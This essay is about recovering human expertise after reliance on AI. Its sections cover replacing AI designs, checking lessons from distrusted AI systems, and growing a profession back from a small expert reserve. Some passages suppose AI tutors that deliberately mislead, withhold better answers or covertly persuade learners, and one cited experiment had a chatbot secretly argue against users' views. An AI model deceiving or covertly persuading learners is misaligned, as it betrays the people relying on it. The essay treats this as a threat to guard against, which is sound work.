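In some ways an AI design is easier to study than nature. Engineers can usually make identical copies, take them apart, and read whatever design files the AI left. But they can only learn as fast as they can test their ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that a proof checker responds within seconds, whereas one attempt to make a new material can take months. A team that needs 100 attempts to find an explanation could finish in an afternoon if each attempt takes a minute, but would need almost 17 years if each takes two months and they have to be done one after another. The rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how quickly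 people could understand an AI-designed battery or alloy.

Replacing the system avoids most of this work, and Naur recommended it for dead programs. The replacement usually performs somewhat worse, though how much worse varies enormously. Ignoring hidden overheads, going back from n^1.9992 steps to n² would make a 3SUM calculation on a billion numbers less than 2% slower. In practice the older algorithm might well be faster, since the new one is so much more complicated.

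The chess program Stockfish is a more useful comparison. Until 2020 it evaluated positions using rules people had written, such as how much a safe king is worth. Its developers then added a small neural network to evaluate positions, which raised its rating by about 90 points. A player with a 90-point lead can expect to score about 63%, so going back to the old rules would weaken Stockfish, but it would still beat every human.

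In 2018 Google and DeepMind reported that an AI system controlling the cooling in Google's data centres was cutting the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average. If operators went back to their former methods, they would use about 43% more energy for cooling than with the AI. The increase might be smaller, because they could keep using any of the AI's methods they had understood. One operator had noticed that the AI used winter weather to make the cooling water colder than usual, which a person can also do.

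| AI design | Simpler alternative | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM algorithm | Chan and colleagues' five-page method | Certainty of a correct answer; numbers that aren't whole |
| 3SUM algorithm | Textbook method | Under 2% of speed on a billion numbers, at most |
| Stockfish's neural network | Hand-written rules | About 90 rating points |
| AI control of data-centre cooling | Operators' former methods | About 43% more energy for cooling |

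In the last three rows, people already had the simpler alternative because they had used it before AI. After several decades, the gap between the AI-designed system and the simpler alternative could be much larger, and some products might have no earlier human version to return to. A society could probably put up with higher cooling bills, but it couldn't go back to older farming methods if they fed only 70 people from land where AI-designed farming fed 100.

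Replacing a system also requires knowing everything it does. The Finnish accounting firm left out a function that its old software had performed unnoticed for years, and found out only when clients complained. An AI-designed grid might have hundreds of such functions. Engineers could reduce the risk by running the old and new systems side by side for a while and investigating every difference, which would mean studying the old design even if they meant to scrap it.

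## Learning from AI systems that people do not trust

The AI system that planned a power grid could presumably list every hidden function in the grid, which would save engineers years of study. It could also teach people to cast pump housings or take out an appendix. But a society might have given up AI because people no longer trusted it. A distrusted AI system is one whose answers may be deliberately or systematically misleading. Pessimists can argue that beginners couldn't tell its good lessons from its bad ones. Optimists can reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so people could learn a lot even from a system that might mislead them.

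### Recovering forgotten facts

In October 2026 an AI model recovered some institutional memory the US government had lost. Computers use digital signatures to confirm who sent a message, and one common type relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. NIST published recommended curves in 2000, each derived from an arbitrary number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen seeds that produced curves it could secretly break. They had some reason for suspicion, since the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, as John D. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

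Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled producing the seeds for the elliptic curves in FIPS 186-4 by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had forgotten its exact words, and he died in early 2023. The colleague who wrote the program didn't remember the details either. In 2019, NIST told Steve Weis, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had no records (Weis, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The sentence did not turn up in searches that year or through a bounty that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced in 2023.

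*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude had the answer in under half an hour. The NSA's program had read the time from the computer's clock, used it to start an ordinary random number generator, and tried the resulting numbers in turn until one gave a suitable curve, so there was no joke sentence.

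Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing his own version of the program to test this. If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd number it produces is the published seed of a curve called P-256. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and none of the seeds he lists comes later than 7,026th in its sequence, so there are about 4 × 10¹¹ combinations of time and position to try. A seed has 160 binary digits, so it can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values. The chance that any combination would match a given seed by accident is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁶.

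Anyone can repeat this test, so it doesn't matter whether Claude is honest. The explanation is still incomplete, because the method produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published and nobody knows why. Valsorda calculates that the NSA could have chosen from at most about a billion seeds, too few for the kind of sabotage that cryptographers had considered possible.

People also used AI to solve dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. He did it in six hours, with very little knowledge of codes or the period needed. He then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. Tomokiyo says AI has cracked most of the list since mid-September,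 but some ciphers with little relevant data may remain unsolved for years.

People can check such a solution by applying the key and seeing whether a sensible message comes out, provided the message is long enough. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, explains how to calculate the length. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, so there are 26! possible keys, or about 2^88.4. English is so predictable that each extra letter of the message divides the number of wrong keys that still seem to work by about 2^3.53. The length at which about one wrong key would still give a plausible message is

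U = 88.4 / 3.53 ≈ 25 letters

With about 31 letters of text in this kind of cipher, one can be 99.8% sure that no wrong key would produce a sensible reading. If an AI system deciphered a ten-letter inscription, a sensible reading would prove little, because a wrong key could produce one too.

The source text can be in doubt as well. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, August 2026) reported a solution to a 64-number cipher attributed to the seventeenth-century writer Thomas Urquhart. Claude took 44 minutes to find it. Readers of Schneier's blog post *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) then asked whether Urquhart's book had originally contained the cipher, since a copy in the British Library lacks it. One commenter replied that a copy in Scotland has it. These are only blog comments, but they show how checking a solution can take longer than finding it.

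The historian Benjamin Breen advises using AI on questions whose answers people can clearly prove or disprove (Breen, *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, 2026). The seeds and most of the ciphers were such questions, so they are a favourable sample. They also concern facts. An engineer who learns why somebody fitted a valve that looks redundant has recovered a fact too, but casting a new valve is a skill that somebody would have to teach.

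### AI as a tutor

An AI tutor is available at any hour and can explain the same point repeatedly. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested whether students learn more with one, and their results differed.

The best result comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), which reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone and would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already stronger gained the most. Google makes the tutor, so an independent replication would be valuable.

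*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in daily remedial mathematics sessions used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor set to coach them rather than give answers. Their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. They seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about how well it teaches, but it shows that giving people a tutor doesn't mean they will learn from it.

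*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the tutor made students less engaged.

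Wider reviews also report mixed results. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that students did better while they had AI, but not consistently when they later worked without it. AI tutors that reasoned step by step seemed more promising than general chatbots. The review's November 2026 update covers 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20, and warns against applying the results broadly to American schools.

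The largest gain came where human teachers ran the lessons, which is encouraging for a society rebuilding its expertise. Teachers in such a society would not have to be experts in the lost skill if their main job was to keep students working. However, all three trials used tutors that schools had chosen to trust, and the tutors taught subjects that many people already knew, so somebody could have noticed a false lesson.

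### How beginners can check an expert

Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and gives the answer C. By the textbook method, repeating the work would take about a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a faster check:

1. The AI system gives its answer, C.
2. The checker then picks a random column, r, of 1,000 zeros and ones.
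3. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r.
4. If C is correct, the two results always match. If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time.

Each round takes about three million multiplications. After 20 rounds, a wrong table has less than one chance in a million of passing, and the checker has done about 6% of the original work. The checker has to choose r after the system gives its answer, because a system that had r in advance could prepare a wrong answer that passed.

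Computer-checked proof gives more certainty, though it mainly suits mathematics and software. The learner states exactly what the AI system must prove, for example that a waterworks' control program never closes both outlet valves at once. The AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a program that people wrote and understand checks every step. The learner doesn't need to follow the proof, but people learn very little from a proof that nobody understands. Someone also has to confirm that the real valves behave as they do in the formal description.

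A rule learned from data needs a different check. Suppose an AI system offers a rule for predicting which pumps will fail. Operators can test it on the records of 500 pumps chosen at random to estimate its accuracy to within about four percentage points. But if the rule is right 80% of the time, they still don't know whether the system is withholding a better one.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) examines whether an untrusted system could convince such operators that its rule is close to the best of its kind, using less data than the operators would need to find a good rule themselves. For one family of rules, the number of examples needed for checking grows only with about the square root of the number needed for learning, so a task that takes 100 times as many examples to learn takes about ten times as many to check. For another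 family, the system can run any tests while the operators see only random examples, but the operators can still catch a bad rule by questioning the system over several rounds. For a third, checking takes almost as much data as learning. These guarantees also require honest data, so the operators would have to collect the records themselves.

People could also ask two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question. If one claims that a waterworks doesn't need a certain valve, the other has to describe a situation in which it does. The first replies, and they continue until the disagreement depends on something the learner can check, such as whether water can flow backwards through a certain pipe. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people judge debates about a story they had not read. The judges chose the right answer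 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Beginners might have no reliable text to check against, and a debate fails if both systems steer them toward the same falsehood.

Learners would need physical experiments to test many claims about materials and machines. A learner could ask the AI for the load at which a bar of a new alloy will break, then cast the bar and pull it apart. The prediction has to be precise, because almost any result would fit a vague one. Learners could also check lessons against existing machines, for example by taking a pump apart to see whether it was built as the lesson describes, much as the Finnish accountants used their old software to work out how it had calculated its results. But a successful test shows only that the claim holds under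 the conditions tested. A bar that holds at room temperature might fail inside a boiler. Some tests are also too dangerous to do first, so trainee surgeons would need to try out a lesson on models or animal tissue before using it on a patient.

Checking an answer against a second, independently built AI system costs much less than running an experiment. Suppose each of two systems gives wrong answers to 100 of 10,000 questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one question, and their wrong answers to it may well differ. But if half of each system's errors are the same wrong answers to the same questions, comparing the two systems' answers will miss those 50 errors.

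Systems developed separately can still make the same errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in AI models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Books printed before AI are a better check on old skills, since no AI system has altered them, but they don't cover anything that AI systems invented later.

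### How many lessons to check

A society relearning a whole industry couldn't test everything it was taught. It could check a random sample of lessons, but rare errors are easy to miss. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 lessons are false. If people check n of them at random, and always recognise a false lesson when they check it, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/10,000)¹⁰

| Lessons checked | Chance of finding at least one false lesson |
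|---|---|
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,060 | 90% |
| 3,690 | 99% |

If each check takes two hours, 2,060 checks would take one person a little over two years, which is a small amount of work for an industry. But finding one false lesson leaves nine others. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, people would need to check about 9,900 lessons, almost the whole course.

Even if people check a sample of 500 lessons and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 60 of the 10,000 lessons are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the subject. Sixty false lessons in a pottery course would spoil some pots, but a single one in a course on running a reactor could be disastrous.

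People can do better by checking some lessons more often than others. They might test every lesson on chlorine doses but only one in fifty on how to paint a pipe. It seems sensible to check every lesson in which an error could kill somebody, and also a random sample of the rest, because beginners may not realise which lessons are dangerous.

### Errors that are hard to find

Checking a random sample of lessons can catch false statements but not omissions. Suppose a course on casting pump housings never mentions that damp sand can make molten metal explode. Its 10,000 lessons could all be true, and a random check would then find no errors. To notice the omission, a learner would need to know what the course should cover, which is unlikely unless they already know the trade.

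An AI system may also leave something out of a course by accident. One trained on the original Fogbank records, for example, would have missed the crucial impurity. The surest way to find such gaps is to do the whole job from start to finish on a small scale and see what goes wrong. People can also ask a rival system what the course omits, or compare the course with an old textbook.

Slow feedback causes a different problem. A baker who is taught the wrong oven temperature for bread finds out the same day, but if a lesson gives the wrong treatment for steel in a reactor vessel, the steel might pass every test when new and become brittle after 20 years of radiation. Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing in a laboratory, but they need to know that the accelerated test matches the real process. If they learned that from the same AI system, the test isn't an independent check on the lesson.

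Tacit knowledge is hard to check because a failed attempt could mean either that the method is wrong or that the learner hasn't mastered it. The Glasgow physicists trusted their Russian visitor enough to keep trying after weeks of poor readings. Learners who distrusted their teacher might give up on a correct method after a week of failures, or spend months on a false one. Distrust can therefore slow learning even when every lesson is true. Evidence that the method can work would help, such as a film of someone using it successfully before AI took over the job.

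### Covert persuasion

A distrusted system might also try to influence what learners want, for example by suggesting in passing that retraining people is a waste of money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this kind of covert influence in an experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

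This is some evidence that a system could not quietly talk a society out of its plans within two months. But learners might use the same tutor for ten years, and nobody has tested the effect over that long a period. The large effect of open argument is more concerning, although people can notice an open argument and look for a reply.

The study is much less relevant to false lessons, because its participants already had views on the policy and could hear about it elsewhere. Someone learning to dose chlorine has no view about the right amount and will probably write down whatever figure the AI tutor gives, without needing to be persuaded. However, people can check the dose by testing the water, whereas no quick measurement shows which economic policy is right.

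### Choosing what to learn first

Learners could start with subjects in which mistakes show up quickly, then use what they have learned to judge harder lessons. Someone might first learn to make a thermometer, which they can test in melting ice and boiling water. With a reliable thermometer, they can test lessons on heat-treating steel, and with good steel they can make tools for checking other lessons.

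An early mistake can spread in the same way. If the thermometer is accurate at 0°C and 100°C but reads 40 degrees too low at 800°C, tests with ice and boiling water won't reveal the error, and people who rely on it will overheat every steel part. People should therefore be most thorough in checking the lessons that many other lessons depend on, using more than one method. Testing the thermometer against a metal with a known melting point would reveal the fault.

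## Keeping enough experts to rebuild from, and how long that takes

An experienced metallurgist would notice that a lesson was telling people to overheat steel, even if every thermometer reading supported the lesson. A few such experts could check what AI tutors teach and train beginners themselves. A society that kept some experts in each important trade would therefore be much better placed to rebuild than one that kept only records. How much better depends on how fast a small group can grow into a whole profession, and on whether people would start rebuilding before the group died out.

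### How fast a profession can grow

Suppose each expert trains three successors every five years, and a tenth of the experts leave in that time. For every ten experts at the start there are then nine old ones and 30 new ones, so the number grows 3.9-fold. A group of N₀ experts becomes, after n periods of five years,

N = N₀ × 3.9ⁿ

A society that started with 200 experts would have about 46,000 after 20 years, and one that started with 20 would have about 70,000 after 30 years. Starting with a tenth as many experts delays reaching any given number by 5 × ln 10 / ln 3.9, or about eight and a half years.

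| Experts at the start | Years to reach 46,000 |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12 |
| 200 | 20 |
| 20 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 0 | Never, unless somebody reinvents the skill |

If no experts remain, the formula gives zero experts at every later date. If reinventing the skill took 15 years and produced 20 competent people, the society would need about 43 years in total to reach 46,000 experts. Reinvention could take far longer, or fail.

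Waiting to rebuild delays recovery by more than the length of the wait, because the number of experts keeps shrinking. If half the experts retired every five years and nobody replaced them, 200 would fall to 50 within a decade. Growing back to 200 would take about five more years, so waiting ten years would delay recovery by about 15.

These figures assume that there are always enough recruits, that trainees become as good as their teachers, and that they can soon teach others. The next table starts with 200 experts and changes one thing at a time.

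| Change | Experts after 20 years | Years to reach 46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46,000 | 20 |
| A third of trainees fail | 14,000 | 26 |
| New experts work for five years before they teach | 6,300 | 33 |
| No more than 2,000 recruits a year | 21,000 | 39 |

Recruitment is easy at first, because 200 experts need only 600 trainees in the first five years, but the last five years require about 36,000. The delay before teaching is probably realistic for difficult work, as the long training of American weapons designers suggests.

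Even if all trainees qualify, they might be slightly less skilled than their teachers. If each new expert has 95% of the teacher's skill, the average falls to 85% of the original after 20 years. A society that starts with 20 experts and needs 30 years ends up at 79%, because the skill passes through more generations of teachers. Starting with fewer experts therefore makes rebuilding slower and also leaves the new experts less skilled, unless trainees can correct their teachers' mistakes by testing their work.

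### British aircrew and deck crew abroad

Britain has tried keeping a small group of experts to rebuild from. In 2010 it retired the Nimrod, an aircraft that hunted submarines, and cancelled the replacement. Some of the crews moved to other aircraft and others left. But planners expected Britain to want the capability back (Jones, 2022, *The Kipper Fleet Rises Again*). Under a scheme called Seedcorn, the Royal Air Force placed former Nimrod aircrew with the American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces, which still flew such aircraft.

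The Seedcorn program was cheap. Laird and Delaporte (2017), in *Canada, the UK and the Seedcorn Program*, cite a budget of £3.2 million for 33 people in 2012. UK Defence Journal's *Maritime patrol aircraft capability regenerated* later gave an average of £2.4 million a year, including salaries, with 32 people abroad, or about £75,000 per person each year.

After more Russian submarines appeared, Britain ordered nine American P-8 patrol aircraft in November 2015. A US Navy officer who managed the P-8 programme told UK Defence Journal that the Seedcorn crews already had about 1,000 hours on the aircraft. The first training course for British crews began in Florida in January 2019 and took only experienced aircrew. The RAF says Seedcorn staff taught new crews there alongside Americans. Four more courses produced instructors. In March 2022 the RAF started its first course in Britain, which was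 also the first to admit complete beginners. It expected to reach full capability in 2024.

The RAF has since taught Canadian crews in Scotland as part of a Canadian scheme that borrowed the name Seedcorn (Aurora Newspaper, *RAF, RCAF blend ‘right mix’ as P8 conversion courses continue*, 2025).

Jones credits Seedcorn with preventing a more permanent loss, but it was not the RAF's only source of experience. Another 115 people were in other flying jobs in Britain, and some who had left the RAF re-enlisted. Seedcorn's low cost depended on allies who had aircraft to fly. The building in Scotland for the new aircraft cost £100 million by itself, enough to run Seedcorn for about 40 years.

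Britain did something similar for its aircraft carriers. According to the National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* (2020), Britain had been unable to fly jets from carriers since retiring its Harriers in 2010. The Royal Navy sent sailors to work on American flight decks while shipyards built two new carriers. The Fleet Air Arm Officers' Association's *First RN sailor qualifies to move aircraft on US carrier* (2013) reports that the sailors went for up to nine months, sometimes working 16 hours a day, and that the scheme was to train around 300 people by the end of the decade. All of them already had at least ten years' experience with aircraft.

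The first of the new carriers first deployed operationally in 2021, but the supply of people remained tight. A pilot needed four years of fast-jet training and another nine months to learn to fly from a carrier, according to BBC News' *Aircraft carrier delay warning from spending watchdog*. The National Audit Office warned in *Delivering Carrier Strike* that there would be just enough pilots until 2026, with little margin if any of them left. A small reserve of experts also leaves little margin for departures.

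### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy let celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) lapse and then brought it back. Its academy dropped the full course in the late 1990s, and training in the fleet ended in 2006. Officers had to learn a complicated electronic system instead, and the admiral in charge of training told Michigan Public (2016) that "we don't have infinite training time available."

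The Navy began teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators again in 2011, and the academy reinstated brief lessons in 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2015) gives the growing threat of cyberattacks as the reason, since satellite navigation had no backup. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the Navy was also preparing a course for enlisted sailors. Merchant officers had kept learning the skill, so there were still people who could teach it.

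How much the Navy recovered is less clear. The academy's course lasted three hours. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* quotes the view that the course taught the theory well, but that learning to use a sextant might take a year of classes. The Navy's school for surface officers gave 26 hours of instruction, including sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator. A three-hour course can make officers aware of the method, but it probably doesn't prepare them to rely on it in an emergency.

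The Navy and the RAF both changed their approach within about ten years, which supports the optimists' claim that societies respond to a loss of skill. But they did so because an enemy had made the loss look dangerous.

### Advice on flying by hand

Aviation regulators are trying to preserve manual flying skills while pilots still have them. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from the United Nations aviation agency, cites a survey in which the 5,650 respondents generally agreed that pilots can lose these skills without regular practice.

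The US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at times for the whole departure or arrival. The FAA had also added exercises to compulsory training, including flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the problem that brought most of the pilots in Casner's experiment close to a stall. Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough, and the FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

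European regulators are more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends manual practice but doesn't require it, and advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it with passengers aboard. Some European airlines still require full automation except during take-off and landing.

Take-off may be the next part of flying to be automated. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, reports that the FAA has proposed criteria for approving an automated take-off system on an Embraer passenger jet. Each new system like this may well make flying safer, but it also removes a chance for pilots to practise during their ordinary work, and airlines then have to pay for that practice separately.

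### The Ise shrine

The longest-running example is the Ise shrine in Japan, where builders demolish and rebuild the 125 buildings every 20 years, though the practice probably wasn't designed to preserve skills. The Independent's *Why Japan’s most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* (2025) says that the first documented rebuilding took place in 690 and that the 63rd is now under way. The work takes about nine years and costs $390 million, or nearly $20 million a year over the full cycle. Craftspeople also remake more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects.

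The 20-year interval suits apprenticeship, because a carpenter who first works on the shrine at 20 can take a leading part at 40 and advise at 60. But Premium Japan's *Ise Shrine February* (2025) notes that scholars have not agreed on why the cycle lasts 20 years. One theory is that it lets carpenters pass on their skills, and another is that it reflects the limited life of plain wood and thatch.

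The rebuilding stopped because of war in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and stopped again after the Second World War. The earlier interruption lasted more than a century, so the people who resumed the work had not seen the previous rebuilding. They presumably relied on records and on carpenters who had worked on other buildings.

Ise is also unusual, because many other shrines once had regular rebuilding and gave it up. The practice probably lasted at Ise because worshippers want a new shrine for its own sake, whereas the US Navy taught celestial navigation only as a backup and dropped it when officers had too much else to learn. A society that wants a skill to last for centuries would do well to find a use for it that people care about.

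### Rules for practice without AI

Few institutions yet require people to practise without AI, but OHSU, a teaching hospital in Oregon, does. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Graduate Medical Education* (2026) requires trainee doctors to acquire knowledge and skills both with AI tools and without them. A training programme may also forbid trainees to use an approved tool until they reach a set milestone. For example, a radiology programme could have trainees read scans unaided until they were reliably good at it. The policy doesn't set a minimum amount of unaided practice, and its requirement to learn without AI covers trainees but not the senior doctors who teach them.

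National rules may put more weight on learning to use AI than on learning to work without it. The draft *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) from ACGME, which accredits American training programmes for doctors, would require programmes to teach the use of emerging technologies such as AI from July 2028, but that requirement doesn't mention working without them.

Qualified doctors are mainly just advised to practice without AI. After the study of Polish endoscopists, Omer Ahmad of University College London called for regular practice sessions without AI, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. Programmers can practice without AI in Codeforces contests, which prohibit it, but entry is voluntary.

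Rules like these would prevent some loss of skill while AI is still an assistant, but they become harder to defend once AI is clearly better. Suppose human surgeons have complications in 2% of operations and AI in 1%. If 200 surgeons each performed 200 operations a year to stay in practice, about 400 more patients a year would have complications than if AI had operated. Surgeons could use simulators for part of their practice. They could also operate with an AI system ready to take over, but surgeons who always expect the AI to step in may not learn to cope alone.

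### Who would train

People can usually find a few hundred enthusiasts for almost any craft, but it would be harder to recruit the roughly 48,000 trainees that 200 experts need over 20 years in the example above. They would be training for work that AI does better and more cheaply, and anticipatory disinvestment would already have put off some potential recruits.

One way to keep a reserve of experts is to pay them a salary. Paying 200 people in each of 1,000 trades $100,000 a year would cost $20 billion a year, less than 0.1% of US GDP. RAND's work on submarine designers suggests that paying people through a long gap in work can be cheaper than rebuilding a team. But salaries would be only part of the cost, because chipmakers also need a working chip factory to stay in practice, and surgeons need patients.

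The government could put money for students' pensions into an independent fund at the start, to be paid out even if the policy changed. This would reassure students who feared that a later government would go back to AI. It would also reduce what a later government could save by abandoning the plan. It would not help a country that could not afford the fund.

### Keeping services running

Hospitals, power grids and farms have to keep working while people learn to run them. If a country needs 46,000 surgeons and starts with 200, its own surgeons can do only a small share of the operations for most of the 20 years.

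| Year | Surgeons | Share of operations they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 780 | 2% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 7% |
| 15 | 12,000 | 26% |
| 20 | 46,000 | 100% |

The real shares would be lower, since surgeons who are teaching have less time to operate.

The obvious approach is to withdraw AI in stages, with people taking over each part of the work as they become able to. No patient has to go without an operation, and trainees can learn on easier cases first. But in Park and colleagues' mathematical model, people who keep some AI drift back to relying on it, so the government would need a fixed timetable for reducing its use.

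The table also shows why it would be hard to keep to that timetable. After ten years, the country would have paid for training under two or three governments, and AI would still be doing 93% of the operations. Voters could reasonably think the plan had failed, even though it was exactly on schedule. Publishing the expected numbers in advance would help people tell slow growth from failure.

People can't withdraw the AI in stages if they consider it too dangerous to leave running. They would have to ration services and accept simpler ones. If a tenth of operations were emergencies, for example, the surgeons could handle all of those after about 12 years, but many patients would die in the meantime. A society that expected to have to shut the AI off suddenly would need to keep thousands of practising surgeons instead of 200.

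### What to learn first

Some trades can't work without others. Suppose it takes five years to train machinists, five to train foundry workers who need the machinists' tools, five to train pump builders who need the products of both trades, and ten to train power-station engineers who need the pumps. If each group has to wait for the one before, the whole programme takes 25 years. If AI-run factories supply what each group needs, all four can start at once and the programme takes ten years.

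AI-run suppliers also let people relearn trades that depend on each other. A foundry needs electricity, and a power station needs castings. People can learn to run the foundry on AI-generated power, then learn to run the power station with castings from the human-run foundry. They should replace one AI-run supplier at a time, because if several change at once and a pump fails, the cause will be hard to find.

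Without AI-run suppliers, people would have to start with the trades that most others depend on, such as toolmaking and measurement, and probably with older and simpler products. If those suppliers are still available, it makes more sense to start with the trades whose last teachers are oldest. A trade with 20 experts aged 70 should come before one with 2,000 aged 40, even if the second is more important, because the first may soon have no teachers left and need to be reinvented. People should also start early on trades that take a long time to learn.

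The society wouldn't have to recover everything. It might decide that people must be able to run water, power, food supply and basic medicine by themselves, and leave AI to design films and faster chips. It would then need far fewer recruits, and an AI failure would do less harm. But the essential services must be able to run without the parts left to AI. If a human-run waterworks can get controllers only from an AI-run chip factory, it can outlast that factory only until its spare controllers run out.

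### Rebuilding alone

A country that rebuilt its expertise while others kept using AI would fall behind them. If they all started with equal incomes, and its economy grew by 2% a year while theirs grew by 5%, its income would be 56% of theirs after 20 years. These rates are illustrative. A country that withdrew AI in stages would lose less income at first, because AI would still be doing most of the work. It could also import what its own industries couldn't yet make, but cheap imports would undercut the people it was training. Its army would be the hardest case, because a weaker army could lose a war before the training was finished.

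The country would find it easier to keep the experts it trains. Poor countries often lose doctors and engineers to richer ones, but few foreign employers would want to hire human surgeons if their AI was better.

Allies could share the cost of keeping experts. If 20 countries each paid for ten experts in a trade, they would have 200 between them. The experts would have to work together regularly, since ten people on their own could easily lose a difficult skill. Seedcorn worked in a similar way, because Britain's allies kept flying when Britain stopped. But each ally would be tempted to save money by leaving the job to the others.
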